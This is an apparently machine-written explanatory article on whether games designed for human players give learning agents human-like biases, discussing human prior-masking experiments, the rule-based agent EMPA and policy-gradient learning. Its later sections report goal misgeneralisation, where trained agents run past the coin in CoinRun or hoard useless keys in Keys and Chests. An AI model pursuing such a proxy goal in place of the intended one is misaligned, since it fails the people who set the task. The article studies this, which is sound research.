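# Do environments built for human players pass human-like biases to learning agents?

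## What a human-like bias is and how an agent could acquire one

Researchers train and test many artificial agents in video games. An agent is a program that chooses one action after another to pursue a goal. Designers made many of these games for human players. For example, a designer makes a key look like a key because players already know what keys are for, and paces the difficulty so that beginners neither give up nor get bored. Here, a human-made game means a game or simulated world whose look, goals, controls and difficulty are designed for human players.

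An agent that spends millions of steps in an environment built for human players may learn some of the expectations the designer built it around. It may also learn something quite different that earns the same points. The agent's behavior can look identical in both cases, so we need to define some terms before looking at the evidence.

### A key, a door and a reward

*Door Key* is about as small as such a game can get. It comes from the Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains open-source software for training agents. A key lies on a grid of tiles, and reaching a green square behind a locked door ends the game. The agent is the program that plays, and the environment is everything else, including the grid, the door and the rules.

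At each step, the agent receives an observation from the environment and takes an action. In *Door Key*, the observation includes a seven-by-seven patch of tiles. Three numbers for each tile encode the type of object on it, the object's colour, and whether a door is open, closed or locked. Only five of the seven actions have any effect: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, and toggle, which opens the door.

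The reward is a number the environment gives the agent to score what happened. Here it is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit) if the agent reaches the green square, and 0 if time runs out. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that arrives at step 20 gets 0.82 and one that arrives at step 80 gets 0.28. Picking up the key and opening the door earn nothing by themselves.

What connects observations to actions is the policy, a rule that takes what the agent has observed so far and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine what the network computes. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards:

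V(s₀) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + …], up to the last step of the game.

Here s₀, s₁, … are the situations the agent passes through, a₀, a₁, … are its actions, R is the reward for taking an action in a situation, and E is the average over chance outcomes. Reinforcement learning methods search for such a policy by trial and error. A reward-trained agent starts from random weights and learns only from the reward. At first it wanders, but occasionally it happens to go through the door and reach the green square, and the learning method then makes the actions that led there slightly more probable. The reward comes so rarely that the game is hard for classical methods, as the Farama Foundation warns.

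A person who opens the same game recognizes the key. Its appearance is a semantic cue, meaning that it indicates what the object is or does. Other objects visibly suggest an action, as a ladder suggests climbing, and psychologists call this an affordance. Both work only on a player with priors, which are expectations held before any experience of the game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives as examples that keys open doors, that ladders are for climbing and that jumping on spikes is dangerous. It contrasts human players with reinforcement-learning agents that start each problem from a blank slate. To a network with random weights, the key in *Door Key* is an index number in a table. If a programmer swapped the numbers for "key" and "ball" before training, the agent would be no worse off.

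### Why a bias needs room to show

"Bias" is a neutral term here. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined it in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples, and a recent review, *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), still uses that definition. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, which together make up what Mitchell called the version space. A learner needs an inductive bias to choose among them. According to the review, the version space also contains at least one rule that fits every past case and gets every future case wrong, so having a bias does not guarantee that a learner will generalise correctly.

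A prior such as "keys open doors" is one thing that can determine what an agent does, but only where the game leaves a choice. In *Door Key*, we learn nothing about an agent from seeing it fetch the key before going through the door, because the rules force that order on every agent that scores. The agent can choose only which object to approach first, which route to take, and what to try when a door does not open.

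Suppose a designer adds a useless ball to the room and always puts the key on the left and the ball on the right. Two agents train in a thousand such rooms, and both learn to fetch the key first, equally fast and with equal scores. One, the key agent, goes to the object because it is a key, while the other, the left agent, goes to it because it is on the left. Since the key is always on the left, more play in these rooms can't distinguish the two agents.

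A change to the game can help us choose between the rival explanations only if they predict different behaviour after it. Swapping the two objects meets this condition. With the key on the right and the ball on the left, the key agent turns right and the left agent walks up to the ball. Drawing the key as a plain block, without moving it, also works, because the left agent carries on as before while the key agent goes astray. Repainting the walls would probably disturb neither agent, or disturb both for reasons unrelated to keys.

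*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formalises this for goals. In its example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is "go to the cheese", and "go to the corner" is a proxy goal that mostly calls for the same moves. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such levels never penalises an agent that pursues the proxy optimally. Moving the cheese away from the corner makes the level distinguishing, because some policies that are optimal for the proxy then lose reward.

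A handful of distinguishing levels is not enough to determine which goal the agent learns either. Training never finds the perfect policy, only one within some margin of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that margin, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere can still fall within it. In the key example, if the key lies on the right in one room out of a hundred, the left agent loses at most 0.01 from its average score. The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but whether training produces it depends on the learner's inductive bias.

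The key agent is closer to human-like, but "because it is a key" covers more than one reason. A player may want the key because it opens the door, or may simply like collecting keys. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) includes a maze game, *Keys and Chests*, in which this difference matters. Only opened chests earn reward, so gathering keys works well while chests outnumber keys. Once keys outnumber chests, it is partly a waste of time. In the room with one door, adding a spare key would help distinguish the two reasons in the same way.

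A human-like bias is a tendency to perceive, explore or act that matches people's and persists when the game stops rewarding it. The left agent's habit persists in rooms where it no longer earns reward, but nothing so far links it to people. An agent that fetches keys only while the game rewards doing so, and stops soon after, has merely adapted to the reward. Persistence is weak evidence of a bias when the researcher has frozen the agent's weights, because a frozen network keeps repeating any habit. The evidence must then come mostly from the match with people.

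### Four places a bias could come from

If an agent treats key-shaped objects as keys, it may have learned this from the game itself, which is the source at issue in asking whether human-made environments pass on human biases. In room after room, a key-shaped object precedes reward and a ball-shaped one does not, so the agent learns to associate the shape with reward. Designers tend to keep such conventions stable across levels, and often across games, to help players. An agent that had found keys useful in fifty games would start the fifty-first with a prior that keys are useful.

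This route has limits. A key's resemblance to real keys doesn't help a reward-trained agent learn what it does. If the designers had drawn every key as a turnip, the agent would have learned its use about as easily, but a human player would have been confused. The agent also learns a convention only to the extent that reward depends on it. If the key is always on the left, its position predicts reward as well as its shape does, and the agent may rely on position instead.

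An agent could also acquire biases from recordings of human play. In behaviour cloning, a network learns to predict the action that a recorded player took in each situation. The recordings include behaviour that no reward encouraged. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (Świechowski and Ślęzak, 2025) describes *Diablo* players who run in patterns just to draw shapes with the trail of ice their character leaves. Algorithms that aim at skilful play would treat this as noise, but a cloned agent might reproduce it. The agent would then have copied the result of a human inclination, but it may or may not have acquired anything like the inclination itself.

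An agent may also have a bias before it plays its first game. A language or vision-language model pretrained on human text and images has processed many sentences and pictures that include keys before it encounters one on a grid. *Door Key* includes the written instruction "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal" in its observation. This gives a language model most of the solution, but it is a string of arbitrary symbols to a network with random weights. *PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) uses pretrained models as test players for new games, and lists prior knowledge of genres, controls and conventions among the things that let them start on an arbitrary game. Cheng also writes that players that rely on search or on training in one particular game may find strategies that differ from those people develop. However, the *PlayCraft* experiments assume, rather than show, that the pretrained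 players learn as people do.

The network's architecture, the way its parts connect, is the source of bias that gets the least attention. A convolutional network, the usual choice for images, slides the same small filters over every part of the picture, so a pattern it has learned to detect in one corner also registers in another. Dubey and colleagues suggest that this amounts to a built-in prior that things which look alike behave alike. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) count the choice of architecture as part of a model's inductive bias. They describe a toy task in which a network has to tell stars from moons and can do so from the position of each shape alone. A fully connected network learns the positions, but they note that a convolutional network's design prevents it from taking that shortcut. This protection is probably only partial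 in a game, where the agent has to register positions in order to walk anywhere. Still, two networks with different architectures could train on the same rooms with the same reward, without any human data, and one could become the key agent and the other the left agent.

Many agents draw on several of these sources at once, which makes it hard to tell which one produced a bias. A model that has read about keys, watched people play and then trained on reward may well fetch the key first, but that is almost no evidence of what the game contributed. To isolate the game's effect, a researcher would want to train the same network, without human data, separately on the original game and on a version with the same rules but with the human-oriented design scrambled. A bias that appeared in both versions would not have come from that design.

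### Score, behaviour and reasons

Calling an agent "human-like" can mean that it scores as well as people, plays the way people do, or plays that way for the same reasons. These three claims are surprisingly independent of one another.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses "human-level" for matching or exceeding people's performance, and "human-like" for showing similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of responses across a population. A machine can have either property without the other. It may solve every problem by methods no person would use, or do worse than people overall but make mistakes in the same places they do. An average score cannot show whether a machine is human-like, because two decision makers can be equally accurate and follow very different strategies, as the key agent and the left agent do. *Beyond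 accuracy* (2020) makes the same point about image recognition.

A common definition of human-like play in games is play that nobody can distinguish from a person's. Świechowski and Ślęzak raise several difficulties with this definition. Children, professionals and casual players play differently, so the standard depends on which people are chosen. More skill can make an agent less convincing, since pixel-perfect aim is a familiar sign of a bot. In a very simple game, there may be no difference to detect. For example, even random choice is a legitimate strategy in rock-paper-scissors. *Door Key* has five working actions, which give an observer only slightly more evidence.

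Claims about reasons go further. Ying and colleagues borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and processes it uses to solve it, and the physical machinery that carries them out. Two systems can be alike at one of these levels and differ at the others. A game agent's "reason" can be the feature of the situation on which its action depends, so that the action would change if the feature did. In this sense, which doesn't require anything like conscious deliberation, the key agent has a reason that the left agent lacks.

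An agent's failures need to be interpreted as carefully as its successes. An agent that cannot time its jumps may never reach the key, and its record will then look as if the key had no influence on its behavior. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity is expressed on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to warn against two opposite mistakes, reading human traits into a machine's output too easily and dismissing a capacity because the machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way.

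Researchers can test which claim holds for a given agent in several ways. They can change the game, for instance by moving the key or masking it (redrawing or renaming it to remove the cue without changing the rules), and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. They can compare records of play from agents and people, step by step, to see whether both explore the same places and make the same mistakes. They can also look inside the network for a signal that tracks the key, then alter that signal and check whether the agent still fetches the key.

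## What human players bring to an unfamiliar game

Researchers need to know which biases people have before they can test whether an agent shares them. Dubey and colleagues measured some of these biases by redrawing a single platform game several times, usually without changing its rules, and comparing how people handled each version.

### One game under several drawings

The player uses the arrow keys to move a small figure along brick platforms and up ladders, past spikes and an angry pink creature. The only reward is one point for taking a key and then reaching a door, which ends the game. Touching the creature, jumping on spikes or falling below the lowest platform resets the game. The game was meant to resemble *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that many learning agents had failed at because a player has to explore a long way before getting any reward.

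A different group of 120 people played each version, so nobody could carry knowledge from one version to another. Players were recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and earned $1 for finishing within 30 minutes. The instructions told them to use the arrow keys and be quick, but not what the goal was. The averages were as follows:

| Version | What changes for the player | Minutes | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
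|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Altered ladder | Ladders look normal but need a new sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Masked semantics | Objects and ladders become plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Masked affordances | Textures fill the empty space, so it looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Reversed semantics | Dangerous things look attractive, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
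| Masked similarity | Affordances masked, and every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Hidden objects | Semantics masked, and decoy blocks cover the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| Everything masked | All of the visual cues above disappear | about 20 | about 40 | about 9 times the original |

In the original game, most people can see what to do from one look at the screen. When plain blocks replace the key, door, creature and spikes, they need more than twice as long. Nearly everyone who saw the original drawing got to the key before the door, but only 42 of the 120 who saw blocks did. Since the layout was the same, this suggests that players of the original had worked out from the pictures that the door would need the key.

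The reversed version replaced the creature and the spikes with coins and ice cream, the ladders with fire, and the key and door with spikes and enemies. People took longer to finish this version than the one with plain blocks. If they had ignored the pictures, the two versions should have been about equally hard. The extra time is therefore fairly direct evidence of a bias that people act on even when it hurts their play, although they unlearned it well enough to finish.

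Plain blocks still stand out from the background, so a player who has touched one and seen something happen knows to look at the other blocks next. To remove this clue, the researchers covered every space on the platforms with blocks of different colours, most of which did nothing. Deaths nearly doubled compared with the plain-block version. Players also spent a larger share of their time getting from the key to the door, because finding one useful block no longer helped them work out where the next might be.

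The affordance version left the key and the door recognisable but filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders, so players couldn't see where the figure could stand, climb or pass. This hurt their performance about as much as hiding the meaning of the objects. Players could still learn that a particular texture was solid and recognise it elsewhere. The similarity version prevented this by giving every platform and ladder its own texture. The researchers also timed how long players took to first reach each height on the screen. With affordances masked, players were slow at the bottom and then sped up, as one would expect if they had worked out what the textures meant. With similarity masked as well, they stayed slow all the way to the top.

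Three other versions didn't change how the objects looked. In one, players could climb ladders only by pressing up and then alternating right and left. Another rotated the whole window by 90 degrees, so that things fell sideways, and the third reversed the arrow keys. Rotating the window and reversing the keys each raised the average time to nearly 3 minutes. Knowing which way things fall and which key moves the figure left evidently helps, but less than being able to make sense of the picture.

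When every visual cue was masked at once, people's paths through the game looked almost random. Many said they could finish only by memorising it. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay to $2.25. The average finishing time of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty because it excludes the people who quit.

Some of this knowledge may come from other games. People know from houses that keys open doors, but they may have learned from other games to expect that a pink blob is deadly or that a level ends at a door. Dubey and colleagues mention further expectations of this kind that they did not test, such as that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress. Their experiment measures players' prior knowledge without distinguishing where it came from.

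### General knowledge and specific knowledge

Dubey and colleagues conclude that general priors matter more than specific ones. In their ranking, the expectation that visibly distinct things are worth exploring comes first, and the expectation that things which look alike behave alike comes second. Knowledge of what particular objects mean and what actions they allow comes third, and knowledge of how to operate them comes last. The reasoning is that a player who has never seen a key can still discover its use by choosing to touch the odd-looking thing on the platform, which requires being able to tell which parts of the picture are things.

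The times support this ranking less firmly than they seem to, because some versions include the changes made in others. The version with hidden objects also hides what the objects are, and the one with masked similarity also hides where the figure can stand. Masking semantics adds 2.5 minutes to the original time, and hiding the objects as well adds another 3.4. Masking affordances adds 2.9 minutes, and masking similarity as well adds another 2.9. Measured as ratios, specific knowledge has the larger effect: masking semantics multiplies the time by 2.4, and then hiding the objects multiplies it by a further 1.8. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, since nobody can show a player a recognisable key while hiding that it is an object. That dependence is a reason to call the object prior more basic, separate from the size of its effect.

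The researchers also propose that the earlier a prior appears in childhood, the more its removal hurts adult players' performance. By their reading of the literature, infants expect objects to be connected and bounded wholes at about 2 months and group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months. They tell a step from a cliff at about 18 months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months.

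This appealing idea rests on only four data points. The times in the game clearly separate only two pairs, with objects and similarity in one and semantics and affordances in the other. Picking the upper pair at random would reproduce the infants' order one time in six.

The dates have also become less clear. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, scanned the brains of awake infants looking at pictures of cats, trees, shopping carts and other familiar things. In 101 two-month-olds, activity in high-level visual cortex already differed by category, and between animate and inanimate things, even after the researchers controlled for size, elongation, colour and compactness. Telling kinds of objects apart is still far from knowing what they are for, so the result complicates the proposed sequence without overturning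 it.

The age at which infants recognise affordances depends on how they move. *Decisions at the Brink* (Karasik, Tamis-LeMonda and Adolph, 2016) describes earlier experiments on an adjustable drop-off in which experienced crawlers judged safe and risky heights accurately at 12 months. Infants of the same age who had just begun to walk stepped over the edge of a 90-centimetre drop on half of the trials. Practice mattered more than age, so the late arrival of this prior may have more to do with when infants start walking than with how basic the knowledge is.

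### A learning agent on the same drawings

Another possible explanation for people's trouble is that redrawing a game can make the picture more complicated, which might slow down any player, with or without prior knowledge. To check this, Dubey and colleagues needed a player without human priors.

They had already run a small comparison of this kind in a simpler game, where a robot climbs past fire and enemies to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses or other inputs. Another forty played with textures that hid what the objects were and what players could do with them, and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs. A learning agent took about 4 million inputs with either set of textures. The agent therefore needed roughly 1,300 times as many inputs as people in the original version and 600 times as many in the altered one. Only the textures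 differed, so at least part of the gap between people and machines in such a game comes from how the designer drew it.

The only reward comes at the end of the game, which made it hard to find a suitable agent. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method, did not come close to finishing even the simple game in 10 million steps. Neither did breadth-first search, which tries possible action sequences from shortest to longest. The researchers then used an agent with an additional reward for surprise, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) had introduced in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*.

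That agent's network converts each screen s into a list of numbers, φ(s). One part of the network learns to guess, from the screens before and after a move, which action the agent took. This encourages φ to keep whatever the agent's actions affect, and gives it no reason to keep irrelevant motion such as leaves in the wind. Another part predicts the next list of numbers from the current list and the chosen action. The agent then receives a bonus that grows with the error of this prediction:

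bonus = (η/2) × ‖predicted φ(next screen) − actual φ(next screen)‖²

Here η is a scaling factor, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. As the agent revisits a place, its predictions there improve and the bonus shrinks, so it gets a larger bonus by going somewhere new. The agent starts from random weights and has no information about keys, ladders or princesses, but its designers supplied the bonus, so it doesn't learn from the game's reward alone.

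Dubey and colleagues redrew the small game to mask semantics, objects, affordances and similarity in turn, and trained the agent on each version. Masking semantics, objects or affordances did not significantly change the agent's learning time, but masking similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. They attribute the increase to the similarity prior built into convolutional networks. That is plausible, but they did not test it by repeating the comparison with a network that doesn't share its filters across the screen.

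The control makes visual complexity a less likely explanation for people's trouble, but it has several weaknesses. The 120-person groups played the large game, while the agent played the small one because the large one was too hard for the learning agents of the time. Each of the agent's averages covers five successful runs, so it would not show whether masking objects made more runs fail altogether. With five runs per version, a moderate slowdown could also go unnoticed. The agents of Pathak and colleagues received grey images of 42 by 42 pixels. If the control used the same input, some of the recolouring that confused people may barely have changed what the network received.

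The experiment also addresses a narrower question than whether games pass on biases. It trains the same kind of network on a human-oriented drawing of the game and on scrambled ones, which is the right comparison, but it measures how fast each agent learns. Equal speed shows that the agent did not start with human expectations about keys or ladders. The experiment doesn't test what the agent has learned by the end of training, for instance whether one trained on the original drawing would head for a princess in a new game.

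### When prior knowledge costs points

People's priors give them an advantage only if the objects in a game behave the way they look. Dubey and colleagues built a simple game to show how priors can otherwise hurt players. It contains a robot, a princess, and rewards hidden in the open space around them. The thirty people who played assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent that acted at random found hidden rewards by chance and, averaged over thirty runs, collected almost four times as much as the people did.

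The random agent learned nothing and would have done very badly in the larger game. It did better here only because the researchers had designed the game so that a sensible guess would lower the score. The result still provides a concrete test for claims that an agent has acquired human expectations, because such an agent should lose points here in the same way. The people's behaviour is weaker evidence of a persistent bias, since the game ended before they could discover what they had missed, and some might well have explored on a second attempt.

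A mistaken expectation can restrict exploration even when it comes from another player. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) had people write advice for the next player of a game whose objects were all coloured squares. In one game, a player read a false warning that the green squares were dangerous and avoided them completely for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times. This is only an anecdote about one player, but a computer model given the same kind of false warning also stayed away.

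People can also do better with no picture than with an uninformative one. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2019), in *Human-level but not human-like*, compared a game that hid everything except the player's location with one that showed a picture but prevented the use of visual priors. People solved the first much faster. If an uninformative picture is worse than none, lost knowledge does not fully explain the 20-minute average from the earlier study. The scrambled drawings also gave people many things to look at and form wrong theories about.

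The same work tested a deep reinforcement learning algorithm on a static game and found that it, too, learned faster from the agent's location alone than from the picture. This is probably because, when only the player moves, the location describes the situation almost completely, and a network given the full image must learn to extract this information from thousands of pixels. In a game with moving enemies, hiding the picture would remove information that the agent needs. But the static-game result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the algorithm used the designer's drawing as people do, since a person who can see the key and the door has a plan before the first move.

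### Writing the priors down as rules

If general priors about objects help people so much, a programmer could try building them into a machine. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), keeps an explicit theory of the game, written as a small program, and plans by running that program forward. It has no neural network that maps screens to actions.

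The theories are in the Video Game Description Language, a notation for simple two-dimensional games, and have three parts. One describes each class of object, including whether it moves, how fast, and whether it chases or avoids something. Another lists what happens when two classes touch, chosen from fourteen effects such as collecting, destroying, teleporting and stepping back. The last says when the game ends, which in EMPA's theories is always when the number of objects of some class reaches zero. Rules can have conditions that depend on what the player is carrying. A theory of *Door Key* might include these lines:

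- If the player touches the key, the player collects it.
- If the player touches the door while holding no key, the player steps back.
- If the player touches the door while holding at least one key, the door disappears.
- If no green squares are left, the player wins.

EMPA has to find such a theory from play. It scores each candidate θ with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | θ, actions taken) × P(θ)

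The last term is the prior probability of the theory, which EMPA sets to the same value for every theory. EMPA is still biased, because the language can express only certain games. With ten classes of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games, but in all of them objects affect one another only by touching, and every member of a class obeys the same rules. The language can't express a game in which half of the red squares are deadly and half are harmless.

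These restrictions let EMPA learn from very little evidence. When objects collide, a theory gets a likelihood of 1 − ε if it predicts exactly what happens, and ε, a small number, if it doesn't. If ε were 0.01, a single collision would favour a theory that got it right over one that got it wrong by 99 to 1. EMPA doesn't need to touch a second red square, because the language guarantees that it will behave like the first.

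EMPA's exploration follows from the same assumptions. Since one contact reveals nearly everything about a pair of classes, EMPA tries to produce every kind of contact it has not yet seen. In *Door Key*, it might touch the door first and bounce off, then touch the key and pick it up. EMPA treats its earlier contacts as out of date whenever the player's possessions change, so it would go back and try the door again. The door would now open, contradicting the rule EMPA had learned, so EMPA would add holding a key as a condition. It would learn what the key does without already knowing that keys open doors, as most people presumably did when the key was a plain block.

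EMPA plans how to get from one contact to the next by simulating possible moves and scoring the imagined results. It scores a win highest, then partial progress, such as one fewer diamond on the screen, then being closer to the next diamond. When the researchers replaced the contact-seeking exploration with random exploration, the agent failed in many games, because random moves almost never produce a long sequence such as pushing several boxes into holes. The complete agent learned about as efficiently as people in most of the 90 games tested.

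Both people and machines played these games with every object drawn as a plain coloured square, and the researchers shuffled the colours between participants. People typically learned a game within a few minutes even though no player could use semantic cues. This supports the importance of general priors better than the times in the platform game do, because here people had little else to rely on.

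EMPA lacks people's knowledge that a game nearly always has just one way to win, so it sometimes keeps looking for others after finding one. In other respects it gets more help than people do. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so it doesn't have to work out which parts of the screen are objects. The researchers also specify which object it controls and which objects are walls, though not what walls do. They say it could learn to identify both with more computation.

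Tsividis and colleagues wrote human-like expectations into EMPA, rather than having it learn them from games, and then tested it on games written in the same language as its theories. They leave open whether it would do as well in environments that fit those theories less closely. Commercial games may fit quite well. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024), which describes another agent with hand-built knowledge of objects, points out that classic games had to be easy for players of any age and language to understand. So a programmer who gives an agent human expectations about objects gives it roughly what the games' designers assumed in their players.

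Later agents of this kind use more precise assumptions or get them from other sources. Colas and colleagues' model starts with a 25% probability that any two kinds of object interact, and a 10% probability that the destruction of any given object counts towards winning or losing. It therefore initially favours simple games, and anyone who disagrees with these numbers can change them.

Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* that EMPA is slow and that its language, limited to collisions between pairs of objects, can't describe much beyond simple Atari-style games. EMPA's successor, TheoryCoder, has a language model write the theory in Python, a general-purpose programming language, but people still had to supply the high-level concepts for planning, such as "open door". The newest version, TheoryCoder-2, has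 the language model propose those too, after a short prompt with toy examples. In the paper's tests, it came up with a "move on top of" action in one maze game and reused it in two others. A reader can find all of EMPA's built-in expectations in its code, but some of TheoryCoder-2's come from a model trained on human text and can't be looked up in the same way.

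## What agents trained only on reward take from human-made games

Programmers wrote expectations about objects into EMPA. Agents trained only on reward start without these and have to learn what to expect of a game from its reward.

### From design convention to training signal

Designers follow conventions that help people find their way in a new game:

- Progress has a direction. In most platform games the player starts on the left and the goal lies to the right.
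- The score is on the screen.
- Difficulty rises. In the Atari game *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and the ball speeds up after twelve hits in a row.
- Opponents follow simple rules. In *Pong*, an early table-tennis game, the opponent's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below.

People may recognise these conventions from other games. To a reward-trained agent, they are regularities in a stream of images, and they affect its behaviour only if they help it predict reward.

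Many agents learn by a policy-gradient method, which changes the network's weights in the direction that most increases the average total reward:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

In this formula, θ is the network's weights, J(θ) is the average total reward an agent with those weights collects, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the network gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. The symbol ∇ gives the direction of change in the weights that increases the quantity after it fastest. The sum runs over the steps t of a game, and E is the average over many games. The advantage Aₜ is the reward the agent collected after step t minus the reward it had predicted.

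When an action is followed by more reward than expected, the method makes that action more probable in similar situations. Suppose an agent halfway through a level expects 4 points, steps right, and ends up with 10. The advantage is the difference, 6, so stepping right becomes more probable. If the agent instead dies without scoring after stepping right, the advantage is −4 and stepping right becomes less probable.

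The update formula has no term for what caused the reward. If an agent is rewarded after running right along a brick floor towards a tall wall, the update links running right to both the floor and the wall, and most strongly to whatever the network responds to most. Any convention that regularly accompanies reward can therefore shape behaviour. An easy opening gives an untrained agent some chance of scoring by accident. In a ball game, a predictable opponent gives the agent a second source of information about the ball.

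Agents may also use the score displayed on the screen. They receive their reward as a number and don't need the display, but the digits are part of the image and may help them predict how much of the game is left. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks how much agents attend to each object on the screen during training. In *Pong*, agents using a learning method called A2C focused more on the opponent's score early in training than agents using three other methods. This is slight evidence that the display matters to some agents, but not evidence that they understand it as a score.

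### The wall and the coin

Most policy-gradient agents also learn to predict the reward still to come. This prediction, called a value estimate, serves as the expectation in the advantage. A small calculation shows how this estimate can come to depend on the wrong thing.

Imagine a platform game whose only reward, worth 1, comes from a coin beside the wall at the right end of every level. The wall is tall, so the network responds to it with strength 1. The coin is small, so the network responds to it with strength 0.2. The value estimate is a weighted sum of the two, with weight a on the wall and weight b on the coin:

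V = a × 1 + b × 0.2

Training starts with both weights at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes a weight by the learning rate times the current error times that feature's strength. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a first error of 1, a rises by 0.1 and b by 0.02. The estimate is now 0.104 and the error 0.896, so the next step adds about 0.09 to a and 0.018 to b. Since b always grows a fifth as fast as a, training ends where a + 0.2 × 0.2a = 1, which gives a ≈ 0.96 and b ≈ 0.19.

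The wall now supplies 96% of the estimate, and the coin 0.19 × 0.2, or about 4%. The coin is only five times weaker than the wall, but its weakness counts twice, once when the weight grows and again when the network uses it. During training none of this shows, because the estimate is exactly right. It shows when someone moves the coin:

| On the screen | True reward | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wall and coin together | 1 | 1.00 |
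| Wall alone | 0 | 0.96 |
| Coin alone | 1 | 0.04 |

Weights of 0 and 5 would have fitted the training levels equally well and passed this test too. Gradient descent from zero doesn't find them, because it reaches the perfect fit closest to its starting point. This inductive bias comes from the learning method, not from the game or its designers.

A few unusual levels would change the outcome, though slowly. If one example in a hundred shows the coin alone and another shows the wall alone, only the weights 0 and 5 fit every example. Gradient descent first moves quickly to almost the same wall-heavy weights as before, then corrects them about 1,300 times more slowly. The strengths in this example are invented, and a real network can learn to respond more strongly to coins, so the 1,300 figure does not apply to any actual game.

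### Agents that run past the coin

*CoinRun* is a real example of this situation. Researchers built it in the style of a commercial platform game to test how well agents cope with new levels. A program generates the levels so that agents can't memorise a route. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents on levels where the coin, worth 10 points, was always at the right end, then tested them on levels where it was at a random reachable spot.

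The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The coin still had some effect, since the agents missed it less often than the researchers calculated they would have if it had been invisible.

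The value estimate behaved much like the one in the calculation. It was far higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference to it. The policy, which was part of the same network and trained on the same levels and reward, had instead learned to go right. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, so an agent guided by it should have stopped there. The agent kept running right all 114 times that it reached the wall.

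When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin much more often, and more variety helped further. Training with so few distinguishing levels could in theory still produce a policy that ignores the coin, but here it mostly didn't. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

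Other games needed more variety in training. In a maze where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear in increasingly large regions around the corner, agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore differs between games.

It may also be possible to correct the goal after training. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that first trained with the coin on the right, then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, without reward information. It learned to go for the coin, so the unusual levels evidently contain useful information even when they aren't scored.

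Agents can also rely on colour. In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, generalising by colour rather than shape. No people faced the same choice in that experiment, so calling the preference human-like or alien would be a guess.

### Keys as a goal in themselves

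In *Keys and Chests*, the maze game that rewards only opening chests, an agent can learn to treat a useful step towards a goal as the goal itself. Opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so almost every key the agent picked up led to a reward. The policy gradient correctly made picking up keys more likely, and no training level gave the agent much reason to leave a key alone.

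The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a sharper contrast in their version. An agent that values keys for their own sake still opens chests when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, though it collects the keys a little too early. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the same agent makes long detours for keys it cannot use.

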